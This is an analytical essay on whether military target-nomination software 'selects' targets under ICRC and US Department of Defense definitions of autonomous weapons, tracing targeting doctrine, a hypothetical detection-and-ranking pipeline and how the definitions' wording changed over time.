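# Whether Machine Target Nomination Counts as Target Selection in Definitions of Autonomous Weapons

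## How a military target is chosen, and which steps software now performs

Under most definitions, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone activates it, it can select and engage targets with no more human involvement. Engaging a target means using force against it, but selecting one is harder to define. Nearly every definition uses the term, yet Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, finds no authoritative or generally accepted account of what selecting a target involves.

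Armed forces already use software that proposes targets, so whether it also selects them is a practical question. Suppose a program goes through drone video, marks one vehicle as a probable rocket launcher and shows it to an officer as a proposed target. The officer looks at the image, checks the location and approves a strike. The program selected the target if selecting means picking the vehicle out from everything else in the video, but the officer did if it means deciding to attack it.

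Someone could agree that the program selected the vehicle and still deny that the program is an autonomous weapon, because the officer's approval is a human intervention and the program fires nothing.

Most of the argument draws on three definitions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organization that promotes the laws of war, describes autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without human intervention. The US Department of Defense also uses "select" and "engage" in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a UN body in Geneva, has been debating how a third verb, "identify", relates to those two.

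All of the definitions of autonomous weapons took the word "select" from the military, which already used it in its own way. Military staffs have long had written procedures for choosing targets, and "select" can refer to many separate acts within them.

### The joint targeting cycle

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) and the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) both describe targeting as selecting and prioritizing targets and then matching a response to them. Both divide the process into six phases: the commander's guidance, target development, analysis of the available weapons and other capabilities, the commander's decision, mission planning and execution, and assessment of the results. Staffs can work on several phases at once, and the assessment feeds back into the commander's guidance.

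Something is called a target early in this process, well before anyone has decided to attack it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and is being considered for possible engagement or other action. A bridge can therefore be a target for months without anyone intending to bomb it. NATO has a broader definition, which the United States formally declined to adopt, and warns that calling something a target does not make it lawful to attack.

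Targeting begins with limits that commanders and politicians set. In NATO, the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political body, approves the "target sets", which are broad groups of related things such as an enemy's air defences. The commander adds objectives and priorities. Target discovery follows, which NATO defines as locating and identifying entities and objects of interest. Discovery only gives the staff possible targets to develop.

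In target development, the longest part of the process, analysts study how an enemy system works, which components it depends on, and which individual objects matter to those components. In US practice, each entity they identify as a potential target gets its own electronic folder for intelligence, planning and legal information. At the basic stage, analysts record what the entity is, where it is, what it does and why it matters. At the intermediate stage, they add enough detail about its function for someone to judge it. The entity then goes on the candidate target list, which by definition contains entities that have not yet been validated.

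Validation is the first formal test. Intelligence staff check the accuracy of the material, and a board then considers whether the target still serves the commander's objectives and whether attacking it would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. In NATO, the board also considers whether the sources are credible, the commander chairs it or delegates the chair, and legal advisers take part. A target that passes goes on the joint target list, or on the restricted target list if a limit applies, such as a ban on certain munitions. Hospitals, embassies and other protected places go on a separate no-strike list, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff say is not a target list.

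Component commanders (those in charge of the air, land or naval part of a force) and other organizations then nominate validated targets from the lists, which means proposing them for action in a particular period, such as the one that a single air tasking order covers. Staff merge these nominations into a draft list in order of priority. Because aircraft, munitions and time are usually limited, the draft may include a "cut line" showing which targets the force will probably have the means to engage. The line is only an estimate, so a target above it may not be attacked, and one below it may still be hit if priorities change.

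Meanwhile, other specialists work out which weapon would produce the desired effect and how much harm it might do to civilians. The commander then approves, rejects or changes the draft list. In NATO, the approved list counts as a formal order to the component commands to engage.

As a final check before an attack, the people carrying it out need to make a positive identification of the target, which means recognising it from characteristics observed by eye, electronic sensors or other technical means. NATO requires this identification to give reasonable certainty that the object is a valid military objective in both function and location. In Sari's account of the deliberate cycle, tactical operators establish at this stage that the object in front of them is the one the board validated. If they cannot, the attack should not go ahead, whatever list the target is on.

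Sari concludes that selection happens gradually across this sequence rather than at a single moment, as repeated filters narrow a pool of candidates. The filters are political at first, then operational, intelligence and legal, with estimates of civilian harm near the end. This is a fair description of how the cycle works, and it fits the doctrinal definition of targeting, in which a whole staff selects targets over days or weeks.

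But the same manuals also use "select" much more narrowly. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe some targets as meeting the commander's criteria but "not selected for action" in the current cycle. Such a target may have been discovered, developed, validated and even nominated, and it still counts as unselected. The *USAF Intel Targeting Guide*, an older US Air Force manual, uses the word more narrowly still. It says that intelligence specialists recommend targets and forces, while it is "operations personnel who actually select the targets". Because military usage includes both senses, it can't settle whether selecting a target means picking it out or deciding to attack it.

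### When there is no time for the full cycle

The process described so far is deliberate targeting, which deals with targets that a force knows about and can plan for. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up too late for the plan, usually within the current 24 hours of operations. Some of these are already on the target list, such as a missile battery that has just come out of hiding, while others are unexpected. On-call targets involve both methods, since staff plan for them deliberately and the force attacks them dynamically once somebody finds them.

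US forces handle these cases in six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In the find step, a sensor picks up an "emerging target", meaning a detection that meets enough criteria to justify a closer look. Staff may pursue it at once, pass it to the deliberate process, keep watching it or discard it. The fix step matches and combines data from several sensors to locate the object precisely and positively identify it. The track step keeps it in view. The target step includes validation, a check on restrictions, the choice of weapon and approval. In the last two steps, the force attacks and assesses the result.

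In deliberate targeting, a board validates a target on paper and the attacking crew later confirms that they have found it. In dynamic targeting, sensors identify the target first and someone then validates it. The legal and operational judgement therefore depends on a sensor picture that may be minutes old, without an extensive target folder to support it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general diligence in both cases but accept that a dynamic target may be less detailed when it reaches execution.

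According to the publication, if the system that detects and identifies an object can also attack it, finding and fixing may happen almost together, and coordination and approval may be much shorter. An aircraft with both sensors and weapons can carry out the whole sequence from find to assess. The passage is about crewed and remotely operated aircraft, and the sequence still includes an approval decision. Even so, these are the conditions in which the least human work separates a machine's suggestion from a human's approval.

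That proximity is one reason targeting specialists worry about speed as much as accuracy. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), from the British defence institute RUSI, considers a near-future war between British and Russian forces and attributes much of the friction in modern targeting to automation and shorter decision times.

### Two meanings of nomination

In the deliberate cycle, a component commander nominates a target for attack only after somebody has found it, built a folder on it and taken it through a validation board. When people say that a program "nominates" targets, they often mean that it has produced the first suggestion that an object might be a target. Someone who takes the word in its military sense may assume that the checks have been done, when they may all still be to come or, in a hurried operation, there may be few of them.

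The contrast is real, but doctrine does not apply it consistently. In US practice, an entity that analysts have just identified as a potential target is also called a nomination, a "target development nomination". This kind of nomination comes at the very start of the process and is only a request for more analysis. Similarly, the find step of the dynamic sequence ends with potential targets that staff have detected and "nominated for further development". A table in the US Air Force guide distinguished validation, as an internal checklist, from nomination, as an external matter of decision-making between commands, but the guide then acknowledged that both occur in every phase. Sari describes validated targets going forward for nomination on one page but, a few pages later, lists the nomination of candidates before their development and validation.

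In all these uses, someone or something puts a candidate forward for a decision. The uses differ in whether the decision is about further analysis or attack, and in how much the candidate has already been checked. Both points are worth establishing for a machine nomination.

"Selection" can also be used loosely. When Task & Purpose, a US military news site, asked retired commanders about AI in 2026, Joseph Votel favoured using it "as part of the target selection process" because it can go through data much faster than people can. His remark doesn't suggest that he wanted AI to make the decision to strike, but in his sense of the word, software already takes part in selection. David Deptula, who planned air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, instead distinguished AI that supports the kill chain (the sequence from finding a target to striking it) from AI that controls it, a distinction that doesn't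 depend on what "selection" means.

### What the software does

Such a program is usually called a decision-support system, meaning a computer tool that gives people assessments, predictions or recommendations and produces no physical effect itself. Sari, drawing on a definition by the ICRC and the Geneva Academy, notes that by definition at least one human decision must come between the system's output and any use of force. The definition doesn't specify how much judgment that decision must involve. The person sometimes has a wide choice, but Sari also observes that automation sometimes reduces the decision to confirming what the machine proposes.

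Nomination software is a decision-support system that finds, classifies and ranks candidate targets and passes them to a human. According to Sari, armed forces have partly automated discovery, the matching of objects against known types, cross-checking between sources and, reportedly, prioritization. Judging how far to trust a piece of intelligence has been harder to automate because it depends on qualitative assessments that are hard to formalize. No existing system performs the whole selection process.

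In a hypothetical example, a force flies drones over a contested district for a day, looking for truck-mounted rocket launchers. Its software detects 20,000 objects, classifies 2,000 of them as vehicles, and identifies 150 of those as rocket launchers. It then ranks the 150 and shows the top 40 to an officer, who approves 36 for attack.

| Step | Objects left | Objects dropped | What drops them |
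|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 20,000 | Unknown | Gaps in sensor coverage and missed detections |
| Classification as a vehicle | 2,000 | 18,000 | The classifier |
| Match as a rocket launcher | 150 | 1,850 | The target profile and the score threshold |
| Ranking and cut-off | 40 | 110 | The ranking formula and the length of the list |
| Human review | 36 | 4 | The officer |

Detection is the first step and the easiest to overlook. A detector, usually a neural network trained on labelled images, draws a box around anything in each frame that resembles an object of interest and gives the box a score. Developers set the lowest score at which a box is kept. The commander and the staff who manage intelligence collection decide where the drones fly, and therefore which areas the detector can cover. Camouflage, trees and bad weather cause misses, and a vehicle that leaves the view and returns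 may be counted twice. Duplicates can be discovered later, but a miss leaves no trace in the system, so the officer also does not know what the table lists as "unknown".

Next the software classifies each object. A classifier can only choose among the categories its developers gave it, so unless they included a "none of these" option, it will label an unfamiliar farm machine as whatever military vehicle it most resembles. To check more specifically whether a vehicle is a rocket launcher, the software compares sensor data with a target profile, a stored set of features that might include length, the shape of the launch tubes, heat, radio emissions and a typical place of deployment. In Sari's description of autonomous weapons, operators define the profile in advance and the machine searches for objects that match it. Nomination software can do the same matching without being attached to a weapon.

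A trained network's target profile is not necessarily something a person wrote down. Intelligence staff may ask for "rocket launchers", but the network identifies them by whatever features it extracted from its training images. If most of those images showed launchers parked in open fields, the field may have become part of the profile. In that case, the people who collected and labelled the images helped set the profile, perhaps years earlier and without knowing about this operation.

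Better training images will not remove a deeper limit, which is that an object's physical characteristics may not reveal its function. The Joint Chiefs of Staff distinguish a target's physical characteristics, such as shape, size, reflectivity and electromagnetic signature, from its functional ones, which include what it does, whether it works and how it fits into a larger system. Sensors can generally detect the physical characteristics, but the Joint Chiefs say the functional ones are often difficult to discern and take careful reasoning. A decoy, a burnt-out wreck and an abandoned launcher can all match a physical profile well and still be worthless as targets. A civilian truck carrying pipes can also match, and it would be unlawful to attack.

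### The threshold

The software usually scores how well each vehicle matches, say from 0 to 1, and labels it a rocket launcher if the score reaches some threshold. A lower threshold produces more candidates.

To see what a threshold does, suppose also that 100 of the 2,000 vehicles in this invented example are rocket launchers and 1,900 are something else. The software correctly matches 90 of the launchers and wrongly matches 60 of the other vehicles, for a total of 150 matches. It has found 90% of the launchers, with a false-alarm rate of about 3% (60 of 1,900), but 40% of its matches (60 of 150) are wrong. Other vehicles outnumber launchers by nineteen to one, so even a small error rate among them produces many false matches.

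Raising the threshold would reduce false matches but miss more launchers. At a stricter setting, the software might match 70 launchers and 10 other vehicles. Seven in eight matches would then be correct, but the software would miss 30 launchers instead of 10. The choice of setting depends on how bad it is to miss a launcher compared with proposing a civilian truck to an officer as a target, so whoever sets the threshold is making a judgement about war and law, not a purely technical one.

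Who sets the confidence threshold varies. The developer normally supplies a default, which a unit may or may not have permission to change. In the US targeting cycle, the commander's guidance would be a natural place to set it, because that guidance includes criteria for acquiring and identifying targets. NATO also has "target selection standards", which state how accurate and timely detection must be and cover criteria such as location error, minimum size and whether the target is moving. These standards are the closest thing to a threshold in the written procedure. But NATO's definition does not include a confidence score, so a staff could satisfy it without changing the developer's default.

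The score is easy to misread. A score of 0.9 does not mean that nine in ten such matches are right unless someone has checked the software's scores against known outcomes in similar conditions. After a change in the season, the terrain or the enemy's paint, matches scored 0.9 might be right only six times in ten, even though the screen may look the same.

### Combining sources

Fusion, which combines several sources about the same object, is meant to catch such errors and often does. In the US dynamic targeting sequence, it is part of the fix step, where it helps confirm what the target is and where it is.

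The arithmetic is simplest in odds. Among the vehicles in the example, the odds that any one is a launcher start at 100 to 1,900, or 1 to 19. The software matches 90% of launchers and about 3.16% of other vehicles, so a match is 28.5 times as likely for a launcher as for anything else. Multiplying gives

1/19 × 28.5 = 1.5

or three to two, which is the 60% from before. Now a radio receiver reports a signal typical of launchers at the same spot. If such a report is ten times as likely beside a launcher as beside another vehicle, the odds rise to 15 to 1, or about 94%. A second source has turned a weak match into a strong one.

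The multiplication is valid only if the two sources' errors are independent. Suppose the second source is a report by an analyst who watched the same drone video. The report adds no new evidence, so the true figure stays at 60%, but software that treats the report as independent will display 94%. This error is dangerous because it looks like corroboration to the officer.

Fusion can also link unrelated data. The radio signal may come from another truck two hundred metres away, or from the same spot an hour earlier. According to press reports that Sari cites, one Israeli system checks whether a flagged telephone number is at a particular address before it raises an alert. Such a check can confirm that the phone is at the address, but the evidence that the person holding it is a fighter depends on how the number came to be flagged. Developers usually decide which sources the software combines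 and how much weight each one gets, though intelligence staff can distort that weighting by entering the same report twice.

### Ranking and the cut-off

The next step is to rank the 150 matches. The simplest method sorts them by confidence, but a military user will generally also want to consider how much the target matters, how soon it may move, whether a weapon is in range, and how many civilians are nearby. The software combines these factors into one number, and the formula can produce odd results. If it multiplies confidence by military value, a match with 95% confidence and a value of 2 scores 1.9, while one with 55% confidence and a value of 5 scores 2.75, so the less certain match ranks higher. A commander might want that ranking, or might strongly object on learning how it was produced.

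The commander's priorities are meant to drive this step, as they do in the human cycle, but an engineer has to turn a priority such as "launchers that threaten the bridge come first" into numerical weights. The commander approves the wording and may never see the weights. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want a nomination to include the reasoning behind it, so that the people planning the attack know why the target matters. A ranked list can include those reasons if its designers provide for them, but a rank alone, such as seventeenth of forty, gives the planner no reasoning to question.

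The last step is the cut-off, which determines how much of the list a human sees. It may reflect a commander's order, the number of available aircraft, or how many rows fit on a screen. At ten minutes per candidate, one officer needs six hours and forty minutes to review 40 candidates and would need twenty-five hours to review 150. Some cut-off is therefore unavoidable in the example, and the officer didn't necessarily choose it.

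The software's cutoff after fortieth place resembles the cut line on the commander's draft list. But targets below the commander's line have been validated, and the commander can still see them and move one up. The officer does not see the 110 matches that the software ranked below fortieth place. Unless the officer can open the full ranking and has time to, those matches are left out without anyone deciding against attacking them.

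Based on the error figures, if the ranking had nothing to do with whether a match was right, the top 40 would contain on average 24 launchers and 16 other vehicles, and the hidden 110 would contain 66 launchers and 44 others. An officer who approved 36 matches from such a list would send weapons against at least 12 vehicles that are not rocket launchers. A ranking that gave more weight to confidence would put fewer wrong matches in the top 40. The officer can't tell from the 40 alone which kind of ranking was used, and the approval rate is 90% in either case.

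Omission mostly protects the 110 hidden matches, because targets that nobody proposes are not attacked, but it also limits which targets the officer can compare. To select ordinarily means to choose among alternatives, and Sari finds the same sense in the law of war. Article 57(3) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions, requires an attacker who can choose between several military objectives offering a similar advantage to select the one whose attack is likely to endanger civilians least. If the twelfth match stands beside a school and the forty-first stands in an empty field, the officer can refuse the twelfth but cannot choose the forty-first instead without knowing that it exists.

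Of the 19,964 objects dropped between detection and approval, software removed 19,960 and the officer rejected four. The software used settings that developers, analysts and commanders had chosen beforehand, mostly without any particular vehicle in mind.

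## What the International Committee of the Red Cross means by selecting a target

In March 2014 the ICRC invited 13 independent experts and officials from 21 states to Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons. No agreed definition existed, so the ICRC supplied a working one, which appears in its *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014). The definition covered weapons that can "independently select and attack targets", meaning those with autonomy in the "critical functions" of acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets.

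The ICRC uses the word "critical" for the functions of selecting and attacking targets. Most modern weapons automate something, but much of that automation doesn't affect whom they hit. Armed drones in 2014, for example, could already take off, land and navigate by themselves. The ICRC's background paper for the meeting distinguished those functions from the decision to select and attack targets, which, as far as was publicly known, a human operator still made by remote control. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2014), a statement to the UN talks that May, made the same distinction. It excluded weapons whose critical functions a human operator controls remotely, and it named the possible absence of human control over those functions as the central issue.

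Defining autonomous weapons by their functions also let the ICRC avoid arguing about how sophisticated a weapon has to be. Some states reserve "autonomous" for machines that can learn or set their own goals, and call simpler ones "highly automated". The ICRC explained at a second expert meeting, recorded in its *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), that its definition depends on the role of the human, not the weapon's degree of autonomy. A crude weapon that finds and strikes targets by itself raises the same questions as a sophisticated one: whether it can do so lawfully, who is accountable for a violation, and whether its use is ethically acceptable.

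In the 2014 background paper, operators still made the decision to select and attack targets with drones, but the drones apparently used some automation to acquire and track targets, which are two of the four critical functions. This is directly relevant to nomination software because it means that in 2014 the ICRC could describe selection as a human act even after software had helped find and track the target.

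### How the wording changed

| Date | What the weapon does | Condition about people |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Selects and attacks, with autonomy in acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking | It does so "independently" |
| 2015–2016 | Selects (searches for or detects, identifies, tracks, selects) and attacks | "Without human intervention" |
| 2021 | Selects and applies force | "Without human intervention", after a person activates or launches it |
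| 2025–2026 | Selects and engages one or more targets | "Without further human intervention", once activated |

The second wording dates from an ICRC report of October 2015, and the ICRC (2016) repeated it in the views it sent to the UN talks in April 2016. The third comes from the position in which the ICRC (2021) first called for new binding rules. The most recent is in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper the ICRC published in October 2025 and reissued in 2026 with an executive summary and editorial changes.

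Changing "attack" to "apply force" and then "engage" makes no difference to software that does none of these things, but the newer wording fits better with how the ICRC now uses "attack", a term in the law of war. The ICRC argues that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates the weapon, because that is the last point at which a human can judge whether the strikes will be lawful. On this view, a person starts the attack, and the weapon selects and engages targets afterwards.

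The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons has always included the word "select", but the scope of the word has changed. In 2014 the definition listed acquiring and tracking as functions separate from selecting. In 2015 the ICRC defined selecting to include searching, detecting, identifying and tracking. Since 2021 the definition has not listed the functions that selecting includes.

### "Select" inside its own definition

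The 2015–2016 wording is the only one that spells out what "select" covers, but the list it gives in brackets ends with "select". The word therefore has a wide sense, the whole sequence, and a narrow sense, the last step, and the ICRC defined only the wide one. Once a weapon has detected, identified and tracked an object, the last step could mean either preferring that object to the others or committing to attack it. People who think selection means picking a target out can cite the list, while those who think it means deciding to attack can cite the last item.

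The list also has no "and" or "or" joining its items, so it is unclear whether a weapon must do all of them to select a target or just one. If one is enough, a motion sensor selects targets. If all are required, nobody can tell whether a weapon selects targets without knowing what the undefined last step is.

The ICRC's treatment of guided munitions counts against the first option. In its 2014 background paper, the ICRC left out munitions that steer themselves only to a specific target chosen before launch, reasoning that they cannot actively select an alternative. In its latest position paper, it likewise says that autonomy in "locking on" to pre-defined targets does not by itself make a weapon autonomous. A missile that locks on to a tank its operator has designated is tracking the tank, so if tracking were enough for selecting, the missile would also be selecting it. In both exclusions,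 a person has already specified the object and the machine only has to find it again. For the ICRC, selecting seems to require that the machine settle on an object no person has yet singled out.

The best evidence of what the ICRC means by "select" is how it applies the word to sentry guns, the fixed weapons that guard some borders and bases. The 2014 background paper described one, the Samsung SGR-A1, which apparently has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it identifies a target and signals a remote operator to authorize the attack, and in automatic mode it attacks by itself. The paper described both modes as having some level of autonomous target selection and attack. The background paper for the 2016 meeting stated more clearly that sentry weapons appeared to select targets autonomously while still needing a human operator's authorization to attack. Neither paper necessarily gave the ICRC's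 institutional view, but the 2021 position does. In it, the ICRC again wrote that sentry guns "autonomously select human targets" although, to its knowledge, users must specifically authorize the use of force.

In that usage, a machine can select a target that nobody has yet decided to attack. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that selecting a target means deciding to attack it.

Landmines support the same reading, though less firmly. The latest position paper counts mines among the weapons that fit its definition. A mine responds to weight, or to whatever else its fuse senses, without ranking or comparing anything, so if a mine selects, selecting can't require much. But nothing comes between the mine's response and the explosion, so its "selection" also determines who gets hit. With the sentry gun, the final decision on who gets hit is separate from the machine's part, which the ICRC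 described with the word "select".

### Nomination software, clause by clause

The software in the rocket-launcher example performs most, and possibly all, of the steps that the ICRC's 2015–2016 wording lists under "select". It searches, detects and identifies. Whether it tracks depends on the product, since a program that works through separate clips may never follow a vehicle from one to the next. The last step is undefined. The software performs it if it means preferring some candidates to others, because it ranks them, but not if it means committing to an attack.

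The International Committee of the Red Cross's definition requires a system to both select and attack targets, so a system that selects targets but does not attack them falls outside it, however much of the selecting it does.

The phrase "without human intervention" again excludes the software, because no strike happens until the officer approves it. An operator's ability to stop a weapon does not exclude it from the definition if the weapon will fire when nobody does anything. The ICRC therefore counts ship-defence guns such as the American Phalanx as autonomous weapons, even though an operator supervises them and may be able to switch them off. If the force reversed the default, so that a missile battery struck every listed vehicle unless the officer objected within thirty seconds, the arrangement would look much more like the Phalanx.

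A program on a server is not itself a weapon, but this is a weak reason to exclude it from the definition, because it could be part of a weapon system. Among the things that could become autonomous weapons, the ICRC's 2021 paper includes networks in which "software for target identification and selection may trigger separate weapons". This wording also describes software with no weapon of its own as selecting targets. If the server, the drones and the missile battery together make up one system, that system both selects and attacks, and it falls outside the definition because of the officer.

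The exclusion is therefore easy to undo. If a programmer changes the software so that any match scoring above 0.95 goes straight to the battery, the combined system meets the definition, even though it finds launchers the same way as before. The ICRC made this point in 2021 about remote-controlled weapons that already identify, track or select targets autonomously. It wrote that turning them into autonomous weapons would take a software upgrade or "even just a change of doctrine".

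### From what the machine does to what the user knows

The definition in the ICRC's 2021 paper no longer included the list, and the paper explained autonomous weapons in terms of the person using them. Such a weapon triggers a strike when its sensors detect something that matches a generalized target profile, so the user "does not choose, or even know" the specific target, or the precise time or place of the strike. The ICRC (2019) had already traced the unpredictability of these weapons to the user's uncertainty about the same things. In 2021 it also suggested distinguishing autonomous weapons from others by asking whether a person chooses the specific target to strike.

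The officer in the example passes the user test because they approved a strike on one particular vehicle. Nomination software is still not an autonomous weapon under the new wording, and the test makes the reason clearer than the old list did.

It is harder to tell whether "select" has changed its meaning. The paper treats a weapon as non-autonomous if a person chooses the target, but it also describes sentry guns as selecting people whom a user must still authorize them to shoot. These passages are consistent only if selecting and choosing are different acts, so that a machine can select a target and a person can then choose or refuse it. Since the words are near-synonyms in ordinary English, it also seems natural to treat them as the same act and conclude that the officer, not the software, selects. Understandably, people read the ICRC both ways.

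The ICRC's latest position paper separates the two more clearly. It now explains "without human intervention" as meaning that, after activation, sensor data and a target profile trigger the use of force. Nomination software may use the same profile, but a match only adds an entry to an officer's list. However, when the paper discusses whether autonomous weapons can be reliable, it uses "select" in a sense very close to "identify", describing a sensor that detects the information needed "to select a target that matches the target profile".

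In its latest paper, the ICRC rejects some proponents' description of autonomous weapons as making decisions. It holds that a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. If selecting a target meant deciding to attack it, no machine could select a target on the ICRC's account, and its definition of autonomous weapons would describe nothing. This argument applies only to the latest paper, because in 2016 the ICRC wrote that machines "effectively take decisions" which people have delegated to them through programming.

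In the 2025 UN talks, however, the ICRC proposed adding "identify" as a separate verb, which would have been unnecessary if "select" clearly covered identification. The ICRC seems to have mostly used "select" for work that nomination software does, without ever fixing the word's meaning. But every wording it has used since 2014 has ruled out calling such software an autonomous weapon. The user test leaves open how much an officer must know about a target before approving it counts as choosing it.

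### Why decision support has its own papers

The ICRC's position paper on autonomous weapons excludes decision-support systems from its scope and refers readers to the ICRC's 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*. There are two papers partly for procedural reasons. The talks on autonomous weapons take place under a treaty about particular conventional weapons, while the submission answered a separate December 2024 request from the UN General Assembly for views on AI in the military domain as a whole.

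The ICRC also sees different dangers in autonomous weapons and decision-support systems. *We cannot let AI be deployed on battlefield without oversight and regulation* distinguishes AI in autonomous weapons, in military decision-making, and in information and communication technologies. When AI is used in a weapon, the ICRC worries that users will be unable to understand, predict and control what the weapon does, which could make it indiscriminate and so unlawful. Decision-support systems give a commander recommendations on targeting or detention. The ICRC fears that their speed and scale, together with automation bias (people's tendency to trust machine output too readily), might lead the user to rubber-stamp the recommendations, "replacing human judgement".

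The person activating an autonomous weapon doesn't know what it will strike, while the person using a targeting tool knows the proposed target but may not think about it. The ICRC's proposed remedies for the first problem would do little for the second. It wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot adequately predict and those that target people. For the rest, it wants limits on the types of target, on the area and duration of use, and on use where civilians are present. Keeping a weapon's active period short reduces what can change between activation and strike, but it doesn't help an officer who has ten seconds to review each of forty proposed targets.

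Because the ICRC treats weapons and decision-support systems separately, it uses different words for what may be much the same function. It says that a sentry gun "selects" when it detects a person and waits for an operator, but that a decision-support system "recommends" when it flags a person and waits for a commander. The machine and the human may each contribute much the same in both cases, but the sentry gun already has a weapon attached. That is a good reason to worry more about the gun, but not to think that only the gun selects. Most of the debate has been about weapons like the gun. Dorsey, Bo and colleagues observe in their 2025 submission to the UN that for a decade discussion of AI in warfare largely centred on autonomous weapons.

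Public appeals can make the distinction even less clear. In August 2026, the UN and the Red Cross jointly warned that the world was close to "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" (Al-Monitor, *World must rein in autonomous weapons*, 2026). In military doctrine, targeting includes finding and nominating targets, so the phrase could include software that proposes people for attack. But the appeal was for rules on autonomous weapons, so it probably meant machines that also use force.

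### Is the list of critical functions the right one?

Critics have objected to the ICRC's approach for opposite reasons. At the 2016 meeting, some participants found the definition too broad, especially as a basis for regulation, because it includes existing weapons that states regard as lawful. The ICRC replied that it was not using the definition to establish a prohibition, and that existing weapons could show which constraints make autonomy acceptable. It could no longer make the first point after it began calling for prohibitions in 2021. Its proposals still answer most of the objection, because they would ban only some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest.

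In *Defining Weapon Systems with Autonomy* (2022), Hayir accepts that a definition should look at functions, but finds the ICRC's wording vague and says that scholars have hardly examined what makes a function critical. Hayir proposes that a function is critical if autonomy in it creates a substantial likelihood of breaking the law of war, which depends on how much the function is involved in the interaction between weapon and target. Hayir applies this test to five groups of functions from a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute study of 381 weapon systems. Targeting is clearly critical, while mobility and self-maintenance are not. Cooperation between systems is not yet critical in itself, but could become so.

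The intelligence group is the relevant one for nomination software. It includes detecting objects of interest, assessing threats and finding patterns in large bodies of data. Hayir argues that such functions are critical whenever engaging the target depends on them, and notes that threat assessment can sometimes make up most of target development. In the rocket-launcher example, engagement depends on them completely because the officer sees only the vehicles that the software has put forward. A speaker at the 2016 meeting had made the related point that problems begin when people hand over too many tasks in the targeting process, even if a human keeps the last one.

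The best reply is that a function can be critical without making everything that performs it an autonomous weapon. Hayir's test shows where automation could lead to unlawful attacks, which is a good reason to scrutinize nomination software. The ICRC's definition is meant only to identify weapons that use force on targets no person has chosen. Hayir's proposal is limited to functions within weapon systems, but if automating an intelligence function were enough by itself, a satellite-image classifier in an analyst's office would be an autonomous weapon, even though limits on where and for how long it may operate would make little sense.

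Hayir cites a more basic objection from Russia, which told the UN talks in 2018 that attempts to set universal parameters for critical functions could hardly give practical results. Russia also doubted that anyone could find criteria for how significant human control must be. Hayir concedes that the functional approach does not settle how much control is required, but treats that as a question about whether a particular use is legal, to be answered after the weapon has been classified. Separating the two questions works well for the Phalanx, which fires by itself whether or not its supervisor is paying attention, but less well for nomination software, where the human step that Hayir would leave for later is the only thing keeping the combined system from being classified as an autonomous weapon.

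## What the US Department of Defense means by selecting a target

The US Department of Defense gives "target selection" its own entry in the glossary of Directive 3000.09, whereas the ICRC has explained "select" only in a bracketed list. The department issued the directive in November 2012 and rewrote the entry when it reissued the directive in January 2023.

The Pentagon may revise the directive again. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), tells national security agencies to adopt AI faster while keeping lines of accountability clear. A July commentary, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, reports that the memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. That deadline passed in September, but no revised text seems to have appeared. The Congressional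 Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that the department must notify Congress's defence committees of any change within 30 days.

### The glossary in two editions

The 2012 and 2023 versions of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* share most of their definitions.

| Term | November 2012 | January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Target selection | "The determination that" a target or group "is to be engaged" | "The identification of" a target or group "for engagement" |
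| Autonomous weapon system | Can select and engage targets after activation "without further intervention by a human operator" | The same, but "by an operator" |
| Supervised autonomous weapon system | "Human-supervised": people can step in and stop an engagement before damage becomes unacceptable | "Operator-supervised": the same ability |
| Semi-autonomous weapon system | Intended to engage only what "a human operator" has selected | The same, but "an operator" |
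| Specific target group | No entry | "A discrete group of potential targets", excluding general classes and types |

The new edition omits the word "human" before "operator", but it defines an operator as a person, as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out. This limits the effect of the omission, because software can't be the operator whose intervention counts.

The change to "target selection" matters more. Under the 2012 wording, software that finds a vehicle, labels it a rocket launcher and puts it seventeenth on a list has not selected it, because the decision to attack comes only with the officer's approval. In the rocket-launcher example, the officer therefore selected 36 targets and the software selected none.

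The ICRC and the department use "select" differently, as the sentry gun in the ICRC's papers shows. The ICRC wrote that a gun which detects a person and then waits for authorization has selected a human target. In the department's terms, the gun has identified a potential target and cued it to the operator, who selects the target.

In the department's usage, either a person or a machine can make this determination, and an autonomous weapon is one that makes it and acts on it. The United States' 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General quoted the department's law of war manual, which accepts that a weapon may be capable of "factual determinations", including whether to fire. The department can therefore treat selection as a decision, which the ICRC can't easily do now that it denies that machines make decisions.

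The 2023 wording is harder to apply because "identification" could mean either proposing a target or deciding on one, just as a committee can "identify a candidate for a post" by shortlisting someone or by choosing whom to hire. "Identification" is also an ordinary name for what a classifier does, so someone could argue that software which recognizes a launcher and proposes it for attack has identified it for engagement.

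The rest of the glossary supports the narrower sense. In both editions, the semi-autonomous entry allows a machine to identify "potential targets" provided that the operator keeps control over "the decision to select" targets for engagement. If identifying a potential target already counted as selecting it, the machine would be doing what the same sentence reserves for the operator. The department also left the autonomous and semi-autonomous entries almost unchanged, which suggests that it did not mean to move the boundary between them. But it gave no reason for rewording the definition of target selection, and someone could quote the 2023 version alone to argue that nominating a target is selecting it, which the 2012 version does not allow.

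### From definitions to categories

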